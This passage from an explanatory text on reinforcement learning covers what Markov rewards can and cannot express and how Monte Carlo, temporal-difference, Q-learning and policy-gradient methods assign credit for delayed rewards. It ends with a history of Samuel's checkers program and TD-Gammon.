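The constraints only need to cover unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Improving any other unacceptable policy one state at a time eventually leads to the best policy, and one of the policies covered by the constraints must come up along the way. For the doors, the constraints include V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂ and V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₂₁. Adding them gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the program reports that no suitable reward exists.

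The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but that size includes the list of acceptable policies. Ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 policies. The method also needs exact transition probabilities and rewards that can take any numerical value. A related problem with only finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two warehouses, there may be no single reward that works in both.

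To estimate how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was higher when those policies didn't all have to tie. The failures therefore aren't confined to contrived puzzles. The experiment doesn't show how often real goals lack a suitable reward, though, because the policies a designer would accept usually have more in common than those in a random set.

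The answer also depends on how much of the goal the reward has to capture. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a designer can easily make one chosen policy optimal if it picks a definite action in each state, for example by giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, and the designer then ends up with one of the others.

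### Limits, priorities and risk

Several common goals fail this stricter test, for different reasons:

| Goal | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|
| Go as fast as possible while keeping average safety above a limit | Independence and continuity |
| Put safety strictly before speed | Continuity |
| Do as well as possible by the worst-served customer | Independence |
| Maximise the square root of the day's earnings | Temporal γ-indifference |
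| Pursue two values that nobody can compare | Completeness |

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a small example of the first. Applied to the delivery robot, a fast day earns 1 for speed and −1 for safety, while a slow day earns 0 for speed and 1 for safety. The designer wants as much speed as possible, but expected safety must be at least 0.

| Plan | Expected speed | Expected safety | Allowed |
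|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | −1 | No |
| Coin flip between fast and slow | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Slow | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The designer prefers the coin flip to the fast plan because the fast plan breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed with a 50% chance of a slow day, the coin flip's expected speed falls to 0.25. The fast plan becomes the original coin flip, with an expected speed of 0.5 and expected safety of exactly 0, so the designer now prefers it, which violates independence.

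Continuity also fails. The coin flip is better than the slow plan, which is better than the fast one, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin flip and the fast plan to be exactly as good as the slow plan. No mixture is, because any chance of the fast plan pushes expected safety below 0 and makes the mixture worse than the slow plan, and with no chance of it the mixture is just the coin flip, which is better.

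Designers often try to avoid the limit by combining both scores into one reward, speed + w × safety. In this example, the fast plan is best when w is below 0.5, and the slow plan is best when it is above. When w is exactly 0.5, all three plans score 0.5, so the robot has no reason to choose the coin flip over driving fast every day.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a fixed weighted sum of them gives the same ranking. This rules out limits, strict priorities and maximizing the lowest of several scores, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. Ranking plans by their lowest score, for example, violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. If one plan serves only the first customer and another serves only the second, each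 leaves someone with nothing and scores 0. A coin flip between the plans gives each customer half the service on average, so it scores 0.5.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity but keeps the rule that a shared first step doesn't change a preference. The result is a list of rewards in strict order of priority. The paper shows that the best policies for such a list keep many of the convenient properties that the best policies for a single reward have, while the best policies under limits do not.

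A risk-averse goal can satisfy the four utility axioms but violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot's utility is the square root of its total earnings for the day. If it has earned nothing so far, a guaranteed 4 has a utility of 2 and a 50% chance of 10 has an expected utility of 1.58, so the robot should take the 4. If it has already earned 100, the guaranteed 4 has a utility of √104 = 10.20 and the gamble has an expected utility of 10.24, so it should gamble. The better choice depends on earlier earnings, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the state includes them.

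Skalse and Abate prove that adjusting the rewards for individual steps can't, in general, produce the same caution when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all possible infinite histories in the same order, their returns can differ only in scale and zero point, so neither return can be a curved function of the other. This rules out the standard cautious curves, including the square root and the logarithm. There are exceptions in environments where few histories are possible, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail and adjust the rewards again for the next one.

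Other forms of caution also violate independence. Suppose a designer subtracts four times the variance from the average return. A certain return of 1 scores 1, which beats a certain return of 0. Mixing each with a 50% chance of 0 should preserve that order, but the first mixture has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5, while the second is still a certain 0 and scores 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* attributes a similar failure to the fifth axiom. In its example, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Adding the first result to the state makes that policy possible, but no Markov reward will reproduce the penalty's ranking of all gambles.

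Some instructions are about what the agent could do, such as Skalse and Abate's example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent may never go back, so the history of its actions doesn't show whether it obeyed. In any one known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. No ordinary reward works in every environment, because the list changes with the layout. Such instructions are useful for an agent that trains in an imperfect simulation, where it is safer to avoid states close to danger as well as the dangerous states themselves.

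### Bonuses for random choices

Many training methods add a bonus for choosing actions less predictably, which helps the agent explore. The bonus changes the objective, and it conflicts with independence. One common version replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with

```
V = (1/β) × ln(exp(βQ₁) + exp(βQ₂) + …)
```

where each Q is the value of taking one action and β controls how strongly the agent favours the better ones. With β = 1 and two actions that are each worth 1, V is 1 + ln 2, or 1.69. By independence, a random choice between two things worth 1 should also be worth 1.

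Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, removes the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. The extra 0.69 is then the value of being able to choose, which an agent facing an imposed lottery wouldn't have. Pitis uses further axioms about choice to derive both this formula and the Boltzmann rule, which researchers also use to model human choices.

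One of those axioms requires the relative odds of two actions to stay the same when others become available, and Pitis grants that it is unsuitable when actions are similar. If a programmer adds a second copy of one of the two actions above, the chance of taking either copy is 2/3, up from 1/2 for the original action alone, and V rises to 2.10, although the agent can't do anything new. The bonus therefore also rewards the agent for the number of actions listed, including duplicates.

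### Repairs and their prices

The simplest fix is to add memory to the state. If the state includes the first door's colour, a reward of 1 for painting the second door differently expresses the goal exactly. If the grid robot's state includes its last move, the designer can reward it for repeating that move. But adding memory multiplies the number of states. A grid of 100 squares has 400 states if the robot remembers one of four directions, and 100,000 if it instead remembers a running total from 0 to 999.

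In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out the smallest memory needed for tasks of a fixed length. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same physical state, make any given plan for the future equally good, and remain equivalent when any further step is added to both. The memory is total earnings for the cautious robot and the best delivery so far for the best-delivery robot. With this memory, a version of the Bellman recursion works again under some technical conditions. How small the memory can be depends on the goal. If every detail of the past affects later preferences, no histories can share a memory, and the memory grows with the length of the task.

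The designer can also keep the memory and send the agent only the rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* covers this case with a second version of its assumptions. Here the agent may receive different rewards in situations that look identical to it. The goal can be expressed this way, but it will be hard to learn.

A reward machine organises the memory as a small set of modes, with rules for moving between them and paying rewards. One for the doors could be:

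| Mode | If the robot paints red | If it paints blue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing painted | Go to "first is red", pay 0 | Go to "first is blue", pay 0 |
| First is red | Finish, pay 0 | Finish, pay 1 |
| First is blue | Finish, pay 1 | Finish, pay 0 |

With the mode added to the state, the reward is Markov again and standard learning methods work. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task where the agent gets a reward of 1 for bringing gold to a marketplace, 1.1 for bringing platinum, and nothing if it does things in the wrong order or steps on a trap. The paper introduces stochastic reward machines because an ordinary reward machine outputs fixed rewards and can't represent noisy ones.

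Designers can write similar goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually reach the market" and "never step on a trap until then". But somebody has to define the events and build reliable detectors for them. A machine with a fixed number of modes also can't count without limit. Richer versions exist, but *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) objects to an earlier one whose rewards could depend on the whole history, because the user has to supply those reward functions, which could in theory specify the goal without the machine.

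Memory doesn't help with a limit on average safety, because the problem is in comparing lotteries. Designers can instead use methods that handle limits or several rewards directly. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for strict priorities, limits and risk, and suggest training on any smooth function of several expected returns by following its gradient. With these methods, designers lose the single score that makes any two policies easy to compare. The best policy may also have to choose at random, as in the coin flip between fast and slow days.

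Another approach is to learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. The goal stays the same if the agent still picks the action with the highest average, but it changes if the designer scores the distribution itself, for instance by asking for the return to stay within a certain range. In that case, the agent has more to learn and usually has to keep track of the rewards it has collected.

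Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare these and other ways of writing goals. They ask how much each can express and whether it works with dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. A selection:

| Way of writing the goal | Dynamic programming | Range of goals compared with Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Yes | Wider |
| Limits on other rewards | Yes | Wider |
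| Strict priorities | No | Wider |
| Risk-sensitive objectives | Yes | Wider |
| Distribution of returns, with the average still deciding | Yes | The same |
| Temporal logic | Yes | Wider, including the order of events |
| Programs that compute rewards | Varies | Wider |
| "Good enough" thresholds | Unknown | Wider |

Three of the table's entries need care. The table counts average reward as wider because its baseline is a discounted sum, but the five-axiom theorem covers both. The entries for limits and strict priorities fit poorly with Shakerinava and colleagues' finding that strict priorities preserve more of the usual structure. A method can support dynamic programming in some form and still lose other useful properties, so a designer shouldn't choose from the table alone.

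### Is the hypothesis right?

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than declaring it true or false. On the more favourable of two readings, these conditions are mild. Psychologists have shown that people often violate the utility axioms, but the paper argues that stating a goal is different from the behaviour that follows from it. If someone's goals satisfy the five axioms, a Markov reward can express them, and adding memory to the state can fix many violations of the fifth.

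Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, are more sceptical, although David Abel also worked on the theorem. They list the hypothesis as the field's third dogma, but grant that it hardly deserves the name because Sutton offered it as a way to organise thinking. They object that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, often without noticing. Completeness requires ranking happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast, and some philosophers deny that such things can be compared. Independence rules out the choices that Allais described. Abel and his colleagues would keep rewards, but they want researchers to know what using them rules out and to try other ways of writing goals.

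Skalse and Abate put the sceptical case most bluntly in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Their conclusion follows if the state is fixed and limits, caution and "always be able to" are legitimate goals. Adding memory to the state answers part of the objection, because rewards can then express the painted doors and the square root of earnings. They still can't express limits on averages, worst-score rules or values that nobody can compare, because those break the original utility axioms. A defender of the hypothesis has to argue that these aren't proper goals or that the designer has misstated them. The second reply is sometimes right. A designer who would accept a tiny breach of the safety limit to double every delivery never meant the limit literally, and a penalty would describe the goal better. But some designers do mean the limit literally, and the mathematics doesn't show that they are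 mistaken.

The dispute extends to biology. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number. In its view, the difficulty is that drives are minimum requirements an animal has to meet, not quantities to maximise.

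*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes dropping reward functions and planning from explicit goals and constraints instead. Its main objection to reward functions is practical. A reward of 1 for finishing a long video game such as Zelda, and 0 for everything before that, expresses the goal, but according to the paper there is no known way to break the resulting value function into a hierarchy of smaller problems and solve a game of that size.

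## Learning from a reward that comes only at the end

A single reward at the end of a long video game may specify the goal exactly, but it gives the learner very little information. A result of win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits, however many moves the game had, and the learner has to divide credit for that result among all its decisions. This is the problem of credit assignment. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace the name to Marvin Minsky's work in 1961. Psychologists studying behaviour had already named the same difficulty the distal reward problem.

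Trying each move repeatedly and comparing win rates takes many games. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the standard error of its win rate after 2,500 games is still one percentage point, as large as the effect.

Learning a value function first helps. If the agent has a good estimate of its chance of winning from each position, it can judge a move by the position that follows, without waiting for the end of the game. The agent still has to learn these estimates from results, and there are two basic ways to do so.

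### Two ways to update a value

Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends and then moves the value of every visited state towards the return that followed it. Temporal-difference learning moves the value of each state towards the estimate for the next state, plus any reward on the way:

```
Monte Carlo:          V(s) ← V(s) + α × (G − V(s))
Temporal-difference:  V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))
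```

Here α is the learning rate, G is the return from state s, r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. The bracket in the second line is the temporal-difference error. It is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, calculated from the one step the agent took instead of an average over all possible steps.

In one example, a chain of three states, A, B and C, always leads to a win. The win earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1.

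| After episode | Monte Carlo: A, B and C | Temporal-difference: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Monte Carlo learning treats the three states alike, because a return of 1 followed each of them. Every episode halves the remaining gap between each state's estimated value and 1.

With temporal-difference learning, the effect of the reward spreads back one state per episode. In the first episode, all the values are still 0 when the agent steps from A to B and from B to C, so only C changes. In the second, B moves halfway towards C's value of 0.5. In the third, A moves halfway towards B's value of 0.25 and rises above 0. A doesn't pass 0.875 until the ninth episode, while Monte Carlo learning reached that value in the third. In a chain of 100 states, the first state's value wouldn't change for 99 episodes.

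One remedy is to store the episode and update the state values in reverse order, starting from the end. After a single win, C then rises to 0.5, B to 0.25 and A to 0.125. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, recommends this for learning from stored data, but the learner can then no longer update during the episode.

### What the slower method gains

Temporal-difference learning uses a guess as its target, even though on the chain the true result is available a few steps later. One advantage is that it can start learning earlier. In Sutton's example, a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the forecaster can already raise the prediction for days like Monday. A Monte Carlo learner has to remember the whole week and make all its corrections on Saturday.

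The more surprising advantage is accuracy. A standard textbook example has two states, A and B, and eight episodes:

| Number of episodes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Started in A, moved to B with reward 0, then ended with reward 0 |
| 6 | Started in B and ended with reward 1 |
| 1 | Started in B and ended with reward 0 |

Suppose each learner goes through these eight episodes repeatedly, with a small learning rate, until its values settle. Both give B a value of 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B earned 1. Monte Carlo learning gives A a value of 0, because the only episode that visited A had a return of 0. Temporal-difference learning instead gives A a value of 3/4, because A led straight to B.

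The Monte Carlo estimate for A fits the eight episodes perfectly. But if what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there, most people would predict 3/4 for the next visit to A. Temporal-difference learning in effect finds the most likely model of the process from the data and calculates the correct values for that model. Sutton proved this for simple processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

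Sutton also gives an example from a game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. The player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, Monte Carlo learning moves the new position's value towards 1, although the win was lucky. Temporal-difference learning moves it towards 0.1, which is the average score the player should expect from there in future.

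### Bias and variance

These examples show two kinds of error. Variance is the scatter caused by chance, and more data reduces it. Bias is the error that would remain if the learner repeated the same update many times with new random outcomes and averaged the results.

Suppose B really earns 1 three times in four. Monte Carlo learning then estimates A's value from a single visit, so its estimate is either 0 or 1. This estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is 0.43. The temporal-difference estimate for A uses all eight visits to B, so its standard deviation is only 0.15.

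Updating A's value towards B's introduces bias, because B's value is an arbitrary starting number early in training. If that number is 0, the first updates pull A's value towards 0 however often the agent goes on to win. The bias fades as B's value improves, so long as the state contains everything that matters.

If the state leaves something out, the bias can be permanent. Suppose the 10% of games won from Sutton's bad position were exactly those that had come through the new position. The new position would then always lead to a win. Monte Carlo learning would correctly value it at 1, but temporal-difference learning would still value it at 0.1, because the bad position has only one value, whatever came before it. Sutton acknowledges this weakness but expects the order of the states to help more often than it misleads. A designer can remove the problem by adding the missing fact to the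 state, as with the colour of the first door in the painting example.

### Everything in between

A learner doesn't have to choose one extreme. It can use the actual rewards for n steps and then rely on an estimate for the rest. This target is the n-step return:

```
G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(state after n steps)
```

This is the temporal-difference target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when n is at least the number of steps left. On the chain, a two-step learner would raise the values of B and C to 0.5 after the first win and leave A's at 0.

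Instead of picking one n, the learner can average all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step:

```
G^λ = (1 − λ) × (G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …)
```

Once n reaches the end of the episode, every longer return equals the actual return, so the actual return gets all the remaining weight. From A, with λ = 0.5, the one-step return has a weight of 0.5, the two-step return 0.25 and the actual return 0.25. Setting λ to 0 gives temporal-difference learning, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning.

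The learner can apply the formula as written only after the episode ends. Eligibility traces give essentially the same result while updating values after every step. Each state has a trace, which starts at 0, rises by 1 when the agent visits the state, and is multiplied by γλ at every step. After each step, the learner changes every state's value by α × the latest temporal-difference error × that state's trace. When the agent first wins on the chain with λ = 0.5, the error is 1 and the traces of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This single win raises their values to 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5.

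After three wins, the values are:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Michie's rule also gives recent choices more of the credit, but it divides up the final result, whereas a trace passes back each change in the forecast. If the forecast drops sharply halfway through a game, the estimates for the states just before the drop change the most, even if the game goes on for another fifty moves.

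The chain has no randomness, so a higher λ always looks better there. Sutton tested a case with a lot of randomness. A walker starts in the middle of seven positions in a row and steps left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. From each position, the learner has to predict the chance of finishing at the right end. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven values of λ.

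When the learner went through each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, λ = 0 had the smallest average error and λ = 1 the largest. When it saw each set only once, the best λ was about 0.3, because λ = 0 carried results back along the walk too slowly. λ = 1 was still the worst, even though Sutton picked the best learning rate for each λ. The problem is tiny and the learner can always tell which state it is in, which favours low values of λ, so 0.3 is not a general recommendation.

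### From values to actions

State values are enough for choosing moves only if the agent knows where each move leads. A program for noughts and crosses knows this, but a robot on an unfamiliar road doesn't. Such an agent can instead learn Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, updates these numbers after every step:

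```
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × (largest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a))
```

Suppose the robot turns left, an action with a Q of 0.4, and reaches a junction where its two options have Qs of 0.8 and 0.3. If it receives no reward on the way, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the Q for turning left rises to 0.6. The update uses 0.8 even if the robot then tries the worse option to explore. The agent can therefore explore at random and still learn the values of the best policy. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to these values if they are stored in a table, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

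Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action next, which can reduce the reward it collects while it is still exploring. In a standard test, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and one action in ten is random. With Q-learning, the agent learns the short path along the edge and sometimes falls off. A related method, Sarsa, updates towards the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next, so its values include the risk of a random step. With Sarsa, the agent learns a longer path away from the cliff and collects more reward during training, although the path along the edge is better once the random actions stop.

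Q-learning is also subject to the optimiser's curse. Because it takes the largest of several noisy estimates, it tends to overrate actions that lead to a state with many options. Double Q-learning reduces this problem by picking the best-looking action with one set of estimates and reading that action's value from a second set.

### Policy gradients and the advantage

Another approach is to adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula, often a neural network, whose adjustable numbers θ determine the probability π of each action. After an episode, the learner makes the actions that preceded a good result more likely:

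```
θ ← θ + α × G × (gradient of log π(a | s))
```

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the action's log-probability fastest. Multiplying the gradient by the return G makes the change to θ larger after better results.

Used like this, the method is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose an agent makes one choice, where going right earns a reward of 11 and going left earns 10. A single number θ sets the probabilities of the two moves, which are currently equal. The gradient is then 0.5 for going right and −0.5 for going left.

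| Action taken | Return | Change in θ, before multiplying by α | Change after subtracting 10.5 from the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 11 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Left | 10 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third column, whichever action the agent takes becomes much more likely, and the small preference for going right shows up only after many trials. In the last column, the average change is the same but the noise is gone. Going left now counts as worse than expected, so it too moves θ towards going right.

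The number subtracted, here 10.5, is called a baseline. Subtracting it doesn't affect the average change because the two gradients, 0.5 and −0.5, average to zero when the agent picks each action half the time. The gradients also average to zero with any number of actions and any probabilities, so the baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on which action the agent took. Michie used an early baseline, the average of past results, and some training methods for language models use the average score of several answers to the same question.

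A single average is a poor baseline when some states are much better than others. The natural baseline is therefore the value of the state, and the difference is the advantage:

```
advantage of a in s = Q(s, a) − V(s)
```

A positive advantage means the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state. Schulman and colleagues point out that weighting each action by its advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

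In the lost game of noughts and crosses, crosses made four moves, and the third, at square 4, was the mistake. Suppose that both players now nearly always play correctly and that the move to square 4 was a rare slip. The value of the position was 0 before each of the first three moves and −1 before the fourth. The advantages of the four moves are therefore 0, 0, −1 and 0, even though all four had the same return. The last move gets no blame because the game was already lost.

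### Estimating the advantage

In practice the true advantages are unknown, so the learner has to estimate them from its imperfect value function. Actor–critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic) that supplies the targets.

Schulman and colleagues analysed a formula that applies the idea behind λ to this problem, which they named generalised advantage estimation. Write δ₁ for the temporal-difference error of the step in question, δ₂ for the error of the next step, and so on. The estimate is

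```
δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …
```

With λ = 0, only the first error counts. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(s). The table applies the formula to the lost game with γ = 1, first using the correct values and then using an untrained value function that scores every position 0.

| Value function | λ | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 (the mistake) | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
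| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Untrained | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Untrained | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When the values are correct, λ = 0 assigns the loss only to the mistake, while λ = 1 also counts it against two sound moves. This error is variance, and it averages out because the same two moves also appear in games without the mistake. When the values are untrained, λ = 0 assigns the entire loss to the last move, which made no difference. This happens in every such game, so more games don't help until the value function improves. With λ = 1, some of the loss counts against the mistake from the start of training.

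Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance. Higher variance requires more samples, but a biased method, however much data it has, may never converge or may converge to a policy that small changes could still improve.

They also treat γ as a setting for reducing noise, even when the goal is to maximize the undiscounted total reward. A γ below 1 gives little weight to effects more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away. This introduces bias even if the value function is perfect, while a λ below 1 introduces bias only if the value function is wrong. In their experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They used the method to teach simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run, and the two-legged ones needed the equivalent of one to two weeks of practice. The bias from γ is especially important when the reward comes only at the end, because that is where an action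 has its whole effect on the reward.

### Choosing between them

Monte Carlo returns, or a λ close to 1, suit short episodes with little randomness, because there is little noise to remove and the method doesn't depend on a value function that may be wrong. A lower λ suits long episodes with a lot of randomness, if the value function is good. Plain Monte Carlo learning doesn't work for tasks that never end, or for tasks where a bad policy may never reach the end, because the learner would wait for a result that never comes.

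In long episodes, it helps to check how many steps back the final reward still affects learning. At γ = 1, a trace shrinks to 0.006 of its original size after 100 steps if λ = 0.95, but only to 0.37 if λ = 0.99. The lower setting will work only if the value function already assigns higher values to good positions than to bad ones long before the end.

A simple way to test the value function is to collect the positions that it scores at about 0.8, where a win is 1 and a loss is 0, and check whether the agent wins about 80% of games from there. If it wins 50%, the values are not yet accurate enough to replace actual results. Since value functions usually start out inaccurate and improve, a λ that suits the end of training may be too low for the beginning.

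| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent often wins, but early states' values hardly move | λ or n is too small for the length of the episodes | Raise it, or update stored episodes from the end |
| Estimates and policy swing widely from one batch to the next | Too much variance | Add a baseline, use more episodes per update or lower λ |
| Training settles smoothly on a poor policy, and more data doesn't help | Bias from bad values, a missing fact in the state or a low γ | Raise λ or γ, or add the fact to the state |
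| Predicted returns are consistently higher than actual ones | Taking the largest of several noisy estimates | Use two sets of estimates |
| Values grow far beyond any possible return | Instability from building estimates on estimates | Train on the current policy's own episodes, or use longer returns |

For an extreme example of the last symptom, suppose a program represents the values of two states as w and 2w, and the first state always leads to the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0, but w starts at 10. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the first state has a value of 10 and a target of 20, so w rises to 11. This raises the target to 22, and the next update raises w to 12.1. After 100 updates, w is about 138,000.

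Normally the agent would also learn from the step after the second state. If the episode ends there with a reward of 0, that update cuts w by 40%, which more than reverses the 10% rise. The runaway growth happens only when that step is missing from the training data, as it can be when the data comes from a different policy. This kind of divergence requires values that share parameters, targets computed from other estimates, and data from a policy other than the one the agent is learning about. Removing any one of these prevents it, but using a neural network requires the first, and Q-learning normally uses the other two.

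Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can also settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong, and that small implementation details can determine whether an algorithm converges. Outside small problems where each state has its own table entry, there is no general guarantee of finding the best policy. It is therefore sensible to repeat a training run with different random seeds and, where possible, to check the method on a small version of the task that backward induction or value iteration can solve exactly.

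None of these choices help if the agent never reaches the reward. If a win requires picking the correct one of two actions 20 times in a row, an agent that acts at random will win about once in a million episodes. Until its first win, every return is 0, every temporal-difference error is 0 if the value estimates started at 0, and the agent learns nothing.

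## Learning board games from wins and losses

A learner that acts at random may never reach a distant reward, but in a board game it can play against a copy of itself. One of the two wins every game that isn't a draw, however badly both play. This method, called self-play, keeps working as the learner improves because its opponent improves at the same rate. Evenly matched opponents also make each result as informative as possible. A result carries 1 bit of information on average when the two sides win equally often, compared with about 0.01 bits when a beginner beats a champion once in a thousand games.

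Games suit terminal rewards for other reasons too. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge the result. They also specify exactly how each move changes the board, so a computer can simulate millions of games. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives both as reasons why researchers have long tested learning programs on board games.

### Minimax, and why programs can't search to the end

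In principle, a program that knows the rules can find the best move without learning, by using backward induction with a rule for the opponent's moves. The usual assumption is that the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the program. The program therefore takes the maximum value at its own moves and the minimum at the opponent's, a method called minimax.

In the lost game of noughts and crosses, minimax would have picked square 3 over square 4, because square 3 scores 0 against the best reply and square 4 scores −1. It would have made the same choice against an opponent who overlooked nine threats in ten, because it doesn't account for how likely a mistake is.

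A computer can search noughts and crosses to the end in a moment, but chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. Examining them all at a billion positions per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. In 1952, Alan Turing proposed what became the standard compromise: search a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with an evaluation function. This function estimates a position's value, and a program can learn it instead of using hand-written rules like Deep Blue's.

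### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM tried two ways of making a program learn checkers. In the simpler one, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), the program stored positions along with their minimax scores. When a later search reached a stored position at its edge, that position's score already reflected an earlier search, so the program in effect looked further ahead. With 53,000 positions stored, it handled openings and endings well but played aimlessly in the middle of the game, because its scores did not favor a quick win over a slow one. Samuel fixed this by reducing each score slightly for every move it was passed back up the search tree, which has much the same effect as a discount factor.

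The other method adjusted the evaluation function, a weighted sum of board features that Samuel had listed. One copy of the program changed its weights after every move to bring its score for a position closer to the score it got by looking ahead. It played against a second copy whose weights stayed fixed. If the first copy won, the second copy took over its weights. If not, the program changed the first copy's weights at random and tried again. Most of the learning therefore came from the first copy's own later estimates, and the program used the result of the game only to choose which weights to keep. Samuel reported that 8 to 10 hours of play were enough for the program to play better than he did.

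Samuel's checkers program soon had a better reputation than its play deserved. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as a former Connecticut champion. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* points out that Nealey didn't win that title until 1966, and that he lost the game through an elementary blunder. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Many people still believed for decades that computers had mastered checkers, which helped discourage researchers from working on the game.

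### TD-Gammon

Looking ahead is much harder in backgammon. There are 21 different rolls of two dice and about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn has over 400 branches, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A good program must therefore judge positions very well. Gerald Tesauro had already trained a neural network called Neurogammon on recorded expert games. For TD-Gammon, he instead trained a network on games it played against itself.

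TD-Gammon's network estimated the chances of four results, a normal or a double-stakes win for either side. The program scored every legal move for the current roll and played the best. After each move it made a temporal-difference update with eligibility traces, and at the end of the game the actual result replaced the next estimate. The weights were random at first, and early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games, the network learned basic tactics such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces matched Neurogammon.

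Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, so the famous versions did use some human knowledge. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. The MIT course notes *TD-Gammon* put its training at 1.5 million games. The program also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by leaving a piece exposed on purpose. The program's analysis favoured a different move, and within a few years almost everyone had switched.

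The program chose moves well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is more than the difference between a good move and a mediocre one. According to Tesauro, the moves available on any one turn lead to similar positions, so the network makes nearly the same error on all of them and the errors cancel when the moves are compared. The optimiser's curse comes from errors that differ between options, so it is mild here.

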